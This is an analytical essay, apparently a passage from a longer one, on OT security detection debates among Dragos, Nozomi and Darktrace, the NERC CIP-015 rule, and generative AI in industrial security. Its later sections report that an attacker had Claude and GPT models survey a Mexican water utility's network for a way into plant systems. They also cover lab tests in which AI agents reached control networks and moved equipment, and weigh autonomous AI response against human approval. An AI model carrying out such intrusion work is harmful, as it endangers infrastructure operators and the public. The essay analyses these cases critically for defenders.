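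Nozomi's more interesting argument is that alerts can be useful even when there is no attack. It says that operational anomalies, such as failing equipment and wrong settings, are far more common than attacks and more likely to stop production. A baseline alert that leads an engineer to a failing pressure sensor is valuable to the plant, even though a security analyst may record it as a false positive. This weakens the base-rate objection for operators who have engineers ready to follow up such alerts, but not much for a small security team that only wants to know about intruders. Nozomi does not say what share of its alerts prove useful to anyone.

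None of these defenses mentions Lee or Dragos. They respond to a general argument he has made prominently, but no competitor has publicly addressed his reasoning point by point.

### Complaints from Peterson and SEL

Peterson objects to the market for a different reason. In an undated interview, CyberCompare's *OT-Security*, he calls himself "a big fan of the technology" but says that many companies buy it before they can use it. A company with nobody to respond to an incident, in-house or on retainer, should not "even bother". He recalls office intrusion detectors that nobody looked at. Vendors' marketing reaches executives and boards, who press their staff to buy something. He thinks many buyers would reduce their risk more by improving recovery or allowing only approved programs to run. He also thinks two-factor authentication for remote access would have stopped many of the publicly known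 attacks.

Peterson sells no detection product, so he is more independent than anyone else in this argument, although CyberX sponsored his podcast episode with the 2018 finalists. His advice applies to Dragos's customers as much as to Darktrace's, because even an alert with excellent context is useless if nobody reads it.

An article by SEL (2023), a US manufacturer of protective relays and other grid equipment, comes closer to Lee's position. SEL complains that vendors are not open enough for security staff to evaluate the AI they are buying, and that "false advertisements" suggest technology can replace scarce experts. It warns that neural networks can fail on slightly unfamiliar inputs, may lose old skills when trained on new ones, and often cannot provide an explanation with their output. It adds that fewer than a dozen malware packages have successfully attacked industrial networks,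 which is too few to train on. SEL concludes that people will still have to interpret anomalies.

The shortage of examples matters much less for a baseline, which learns from normal traffic, but the complaints about explanations and openness do apply to baselines. After the S4 challenge failed, a buyer in 2023 had little to go on beyond a vendor's own claims and MITRE's single scenario.

### The dispute over "anomalous" in the US grid rule

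The disagreement extended to regulation in January 2023, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, to draft a rule requiring power companies to monitor their internal networks. FERC's objectives included having companies develop baselines of their network traffic.

The resulting standard, NERC's *CIP-015-1*, applies to the grid's high-impact control systems and to medium-impact ones with outside network connections. Companies must collect network data from places they choose according to risk, use "one or more method(s) to detect anomalous network activity", and evaluate what they detect to decide on further action. A documented baseline is one example of acceptable evidence, but the standard does not require one, nor does it require a product to block anything.

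Much then depends on what "anomalous" means. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024), the drafting team says it considered a formal definition but found the dictionary's adequate. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), which is non-binding guidance, describes anomalous traffic as "unexpected, undesired, unusual, or undetermined". It adds that the word does not refer to the technology that vendors sell as anomaly detection. Companies can still comply by using that technology, and the guidance also discusses signatures, behavioral detections, searches for indicators of compromise and configuration checks. It warns of "high rates of false positive alerts until tuning can be completed" and accepts that a company may suppress alerts during work such as turbine maintenance.

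Dragos and Nozomi each found support for their products in this wording. *Key Insights for NERC CIP-015 Compliance*, which a Dragos consultant wrote in July 2024, distinguishes "anomaly detection" from "detecting anomalous activity". It argues that anomaly detection alone produces too many false positives and can miss some anomalies, so a company should use all four of Dragos's detection types. Nozomi Networks' *NERC CIP-015 in Practice #5* argues that signatures alone cannot meet the rule's intent, because they lag behind new attacks and miss intruders who use legitimate tools and passwords. It also warns against equating "anomalous" with "malicious", since an analyst must investigate an anomaly to learn whether it is malicious.

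NERC's guidance supports Dragos on the meaning of the word, but it doesn't support the idea that a company needs four types of detection, since one method can be enough. Nozomi's claim about signatures also goes beyond the standard's text, although FERC's original interest in baselines gives the claim some basis.

The dispute is partly about vocabulary. NERC and Dragos use "behavioral" detection to mean recognizing attackers' techniques, such as surveying remote machines, especially techniques seen in earlier industrial attacks. Nozomi's article uses the term for mathematics that finds statistically unusual traffic, which Dragos would call modeling. A utility that asks both companies for behavioral detection could therefore receive two different things.

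In practice, Dragos and Nozomi now recommend much the same mixture of detection methods. Dragos wrote in 2024 that its platform builds a baseline of devices and communications and raises alerts on changes to it, and that modeling can reveal failing equipment. Nozomi concedes that monitoring individual process values brings more noise and maintenance, and advises smaller teams to concentrate on network-level changes, statistical detection and signatures. The companies still differ in emphasis. Nozomi describes deviation from a baseline as central to much of what utilities are installing, whereas Dragos says its baseline alerts are mostly for threat hunting and forensic work, alongside other detections. Darktrace differs more from both because it treats anomaly detection as the main method.

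There is no good evidence that Lee brought about this convergence. Security Matters was already selling anomaly detection with a library of more than 300 industrial threat indicators in January 2018, two months after Lee's webcast and six months before Dragos's white paper. Dragos also received advice in favor of AI from Idaho National Laboratory, which reviewed one of its data-sharing programs at the company's request. In *Neighborhood Keeper Program Review*, Hahn, Spirito and colleagues (2021) told Dragos that AI and machine learning could be essential in supporting the analysis of events and might help to detect attackers. NERC's drafting team attributed its flexible wording to the variety of networks and the likelihood of new products.

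The rule will not provide a test of anyone's claims soon. FERC approved an expanded version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026, but the first obligations, for control centers, begin in October 2028 and the last in October 2031, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026). Dragos also reports that only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring of any kind.

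## 2025–2026: Generative AI, disputed threats and Dragos's own AI product

The products that Lee criticized in 2017 learned patterns in network traffic. Generative AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text and code, so it can help attackers build tools and help defenders investigate alerts. Lee has commented on both uses, and his company has sold a generative AI assistant since June 2026.

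In a January 2026 interview for Cyber Daily's *OT overload*, Lee said of AI cyber threats, "I think there's a lot of hype there." He worried more that companies were adding software and connections until they no longer understood how their operations ran. He divided the history of industrial attacks into phases. Attacks were rare for a long time, partly because an attacker had to tailor each one to a particular kind of plant. PIPEDREAM, an attack toolkit he dates to 2021, was the first that attackers could reuse across industries. By 2024, Dragos had found states sharing knowledge of industrial systems with other groups. Lee expected the next phase to come from companies installing AI and complex automation in their own plants.

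### ZionSiphon

Three months later, a dispute over malware gave this view some support. On April 16, Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware written to find Israeli water plants and raise their chlorine levels. Dragos replied on April 23, according to The Hacker News (2026). In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, malware analyst Jimmy Wylie called the malware "a poor attempt at generating OT malware using an LLM". He found that the programs and folders it searched for to recognize a desalination plant were fictional. He also found errors in most of its other functions and estimated that a working version would take months of research into a specific plant. CyberScoop's *Dragos* reports that he dismissed the malware as "hype".

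Other companies reached similar conclusions. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* describes the malware as probably a mock-up or a non-working proof of concept. Nozomi adds that a plant's chemical pumps are sized for normal operation, so even a working command could not make them deliver a vastly larger dose. DomainTools, an internet-intelligence company, concluded in its *Threat Intelligence Report* that the malware does not work as a weapon against industrial systems.

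Darktrace itself had called the malware unfinished, and SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities*, which reports Darktrace's findings, describes a real-world effect as unlikely. Wylie's criticism that Darktrace's analysis "overstated" the danger therefore seems to fit some later coverage better than the findings. Darktrace mainly argued that attackers were increasingly experimenting with malware for industrial systems. One broken sample is poor evidence of a trend, but Wylie wrote that Dragos regularly comes across such attempts, including some generated by language models.

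The remaining disagreement was about what defenders should focus on. Wylie argued that water utilities have little time to spare and should spend it defending against groups that have already broken into such facilities. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems.

### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

A real hacking campaign against several Mexican government organizations provided better evidence of what AI could do for an attacker. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered material from the campaign in late February 2026. They asked Dragos to examine the part that concerned a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. An unknown attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Small Wars Journal (2026) covered Dragos's findings on May 12.

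According to Dragos's *AI in the Breach*, the attacker entered the utility's office network in January without having set out to reach the plant, and showed no sign of knowing much about industrial systems. Claude surveyed the network, identified a system connected to plant operations, judged it a valuable target and looked for a way in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

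Dragos concludes from this that AI can point an intruder who knows nothing about industrial systems toward them. Its analysts estimate that AI can also cut the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours, though nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI for comparison. According to Dragos, the methods were already public and the AI contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment. The company also says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

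The case is also relevant to the older argument about detection. If AI mostly carries out known methods faster, behavior rules should still work, but indicators such as file hashes become even less useful because an attacker can generate new files for every victim. This is an inference, because Dragos does not report testing any detection method against the intrusion.

### How Lee's position had changed by September

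Lee presented a webinar on September 10 with Garrett Bladow, a Dragos engineer. The announcement, Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), lists nearly the same phases that Lee had described in January, but replaces the last one, companies' adoption of AI, with an "AI era" in which attackers use AI to speed up attacks on OT. This wording is the company's, and Dragos also promised that the webinar would separate real changes from hype. But Lee had written something similar under his own name in June, saying that adversaries were using AI "to accelerate reconnaissance" and improve their targeting.

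Since January, Gambit had recovered the evidence from Mexico, and Lee had done non-public work with AI developers, which outsiders cannot assess. In August, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others warned of attacks on Siemens industrial controllers. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* that the attackers were using AI. These were good reasons to take the threat more seriously. Lee also had a new commercial reason to do so. His June statement appeared in the post that launched Dragos's AI assistant, and faster attackers make such a product easier to sell.

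Later evidence supports the change. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The results make the absence of autonomous attacks in Dragos's casework less reassuring, though they do not show that criminals are using AI this way.

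Dragos and others describe a high threat, but victims have still publicly acknowledged few damaging attacks other than ransomware. Peterson raised this gap with Lee in the spring, in a podcast episode listed on Audible as *Interview With Rob Lee On Dragos At 10*.

### The 5-day and 42-day figures

Lee raised his January concern again the day after the webinar, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), published by the World Economic Forum. He wrote that companies were moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where software can affect physical equipment, and that some were exploring AI agents for battery farms, wind farms and mines. He said boards and investors were pushing for adoption, which left less time for testing.

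Lee warned that an AI vendor might disappear in a market crash, leaving a plant dependent on software that no longer works. He also warned that an owner might lack the records to find the cause of a failure. If a battery farm suddenly stops supplying power, for example, investigators need to know whether an AI agent, an operator or an intruder sent the command. Lee advised companies to test AI as rigorously as control systems, install monitoring first and keep the ability to run without AI.

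Lee supported monitoring by citing Dragos's 2026 annual report, in which industrial organizations with comprehensive visibility into their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with an industry-wide average of 42. His article gives no sample size and does not adjust for other differences between the groups.

Those differences could be large. A company that can afford comprehensive monitoring probably also has more security staff, better backups and a practiced response plan, all of which shorten an incident. Suppose monitoring has no effect, and companies with a response team contain ransomware in 5 days while the rest take 50. If 18% of companies have such a team, the industry average is 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 50, or about 42 days. If every company with comprehensive monitoring also has a response team, that group averages 5 days, and the example matches Lee's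 figures without any effect from monitoring.

Monitoring very likely helps, since defenders can respond sooner to an intrusion they can see, but the figures do not show how much of the 37-day difference it explains. A better study would compare companies of similar size and staffing, or the same companies before and after they installed monitoring. A few incidents that last for months can also distort an average. Dragos, which collected the data, sells the monitoring that Lee was recommending.

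### EmberAI

Dragos used AI in its own work before it launched an AI assistant. In September 2025, it released a version of its platform that used AI to speed up the company's analysis of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In a post from that period, *Building AI for OT Security*, Dragos called AI a "force multiplier" for analysts and announced plans for an assistant. It launched the assistant, EmberAI, on June 23, 2026.

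EmberAI runs inside the Dragos platform and answers questions in ordinary language. Dragos' brochure *The AI That Actually Knows OT* (2026) gives examples of what an analyst can ask for, such as all devices that first appeared in the past seven days, recent Dragos advisories that apply to the plant's equipment, or a timeline of alerts on two machines.

EmberAI answers questions by combining the customer's own data with Dragos's collection of industrial security data. Dragos says in its launch announcement that the collection includes more than ten years of tracking attackers, incident response records, vulnerability research, knowledge of over 600 industrial protocols and more than five petabytes of network data a day. EmberAI can match alerts to known attackers' methods and help write incident summaries. Dragos says customers' data stays in their own environment and the person protecting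 a plant "must own the final decision".

In Dragos's launch post, *What If Every Cybersecurity Analyst Had Ten Years of OT Experience?*, Lee wrote that AI had "finally started showing significant results", but only with good data. He also wrote that AI would not replace analysts, which is consistent with his papers from 2016. His new enthusiasm is also compatible with his earlier criticism, because he had objected to relying on anomaly detection. EmberAI helps people interpret alerts and supplies the context that Dragos's staff found missing from alerts.

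The marketing is harder to reconcile with that criticism. Lee once accused vendors of "over-pitching" machine learning, and Dragos now sells "the AI that actually knows OT". Its promises have also grown. In 2025, Dragos wanted AI to turn office-security staff into "proficient entry-level" OT analysts. In June 2026, Lee wrote that such staff could now work "as if they have a decade of OT". In its July brochure, Dragos promised that every analyst could perform "like an OT expert from day one" and claimed that EmberAI cuts investigations "from hours to minutes".

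Lee's post, the press release and the brochure contain no test or accuracy figure to support any of these claims. The press release quotes a note from the research firm Gartner about cutting through vendors' AI hype, but the quoted passage recommends choosing a specialized system over a cloud-based global model that takes in sensitive data. That advice has little to do with whether EmberAI's answers are right.

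Dragos could test this fairly easily. Experts could list the advisories that apply to a plant, then count how many EmberAI misses and how many it wrongly adds. Dragos could also give experienced and new analysts the same alerts, with and without EmberAI, and compare their decisions. Missing an advisory would be the more dangerous error, because an analyst who believes a plant is unaffected has little reason to look further.

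Leaving the decision to a person only partly solves this problem. Dragos says that analysts can check the basis for each recommendation, but inexperienced analysts, who have the most to gain from EmberAI, are the least likely to notice a mistake. Until Dragos publishes such results, EmberAI does not meet the standard of evidence that Lee's criticism implies for other vendors. When Dragos appointed Rob T. Lee in November, Robert M. Lee said that AI's impact on customers' operations "hasn't been fully explored".

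### Dragos's test of AI on its own software

Dragos has published much better evidence about another use of AI. It joined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. By May 22, they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Dragos used the model to search its own products. In *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, Lavender called this "a new tool" and not a substitute for the company's established research.

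Bladow explains the method in Dragos' *Refuted by Default*. One group of AI agents is told to report every possible flaw. A second group tries to disprove each report. These agents see the claim without its explanation, because they tended to accept persuasive explanations. If they are unsure, they reject the claim. Other agents then try to demonstrate the remaining flaws on isolated copies of the software, and a final agent looks for weaknesses in the written case.

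The largest run covered 63 code repositories in three days and flagged 2,094 possible flaws. The second group rejected about 79% of them, leaving 440. The agents also combined flaws into ten possible attack sequences and tried them on a running system. Five worked completely, four worked in part and one failed. The AI had rated eight of the ten as critical before these trials, but only two were critical afterward.

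The 79% is not a true false-positive rate. The agents may have rejected some real flaws, especially since they were told to reject anything they were unsure about, and the failed sequence shows that a flaw can survive this stage without being real. As a partial check for missed flaws, Dragos required each code-search method to find at least four of six known problems. In one check, the AI correctly showed that one of the six was not a problem. Bladow also describes an expensive failure in which 748 agents confirmed nothing because their test account could not reach the code. After Dragos fixed the account, a new run confirmed 12 flaws.

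The results illustrate the false-alarm problem that Lee's side has long raised about anomaly detection. Bladow writes that engineers would uninstall an unfiltered tool within a week. Dragos has shown that it can measure an AI system's mistakes and is willing to publish them, but the figures are its own and concern a different task from EmberAI's, so they cannot establish how accurate EmberAI is.

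### Whether AI should act without approval

Vendors differ on how far AI should go beyond advice. Darktrace says its OT product can cut off only the unusual activity while a device keeps working normally. Customers can configure this for individual devices, types of device or sections of the network, and can let the software act by itself or require a person to confirm its actions. *Operational Resilience in the Age of AI* (Eserjose, 2026), published in Claroty's Nexus, describes a more limited role, in which defenders may use AI to combine signals from a plant "at machine speed" and judge the intent behind changes. According to the IEEE Computer Society, most industrial AI agents outside security products also still watch for anomalies and leave the decision to people.

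The argument for autonomous response is that a person may be too slow. If an attacker can reach a control network in 16 minutes, as happened in Booz Allen's laboratory, an alert at three in the morning may not reach an analyst in time. Darktrace argues that an automatic block gives the security team more time to investigate. The Mexican case supports the general concern about speed, since AI shortened the time between entering the office network and trying to reach the plant.

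The case for human approval is that a wrong block can itself disrupt a physical process, and the S4 and MITRE tests did not show how often a product would make that mistake. Language models can also give different responses to the same input, because their designers usually build in some randomness, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* explains. A plant therefore could not assume that a model that made the right decision in a test would make it again. This objection applies to products that let a language model decide, but not necessarily to Darktrace's.

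Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different actions. Automatically blocking a new connection from the office network to the plant could stop an intruder early, and a mistake might mean a contractor has to call for access. Blocking a command to a running turbine is much riskier. An operator could automate the first and require approval for the second, and Darktrace's settings appear to permit something like this.

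Lee has said little directly about autonomous response. In the EmberAI post he wrote that AI's role in OT is "not to remove people from the decision-making process" and that human judgment will remain essential "for the foreseeable future". In his World Economic Forum article he warned against adding autonomous decisions to plants that lack monitoring. He does not say in either piece whether a well-monitored plant should let a security product block an attack by itself. Rob T. Lee has been more specific about the questions owners must answer, including what a model may touch and when a person must be involved, but he did not answer them in the announcement of his appointment.
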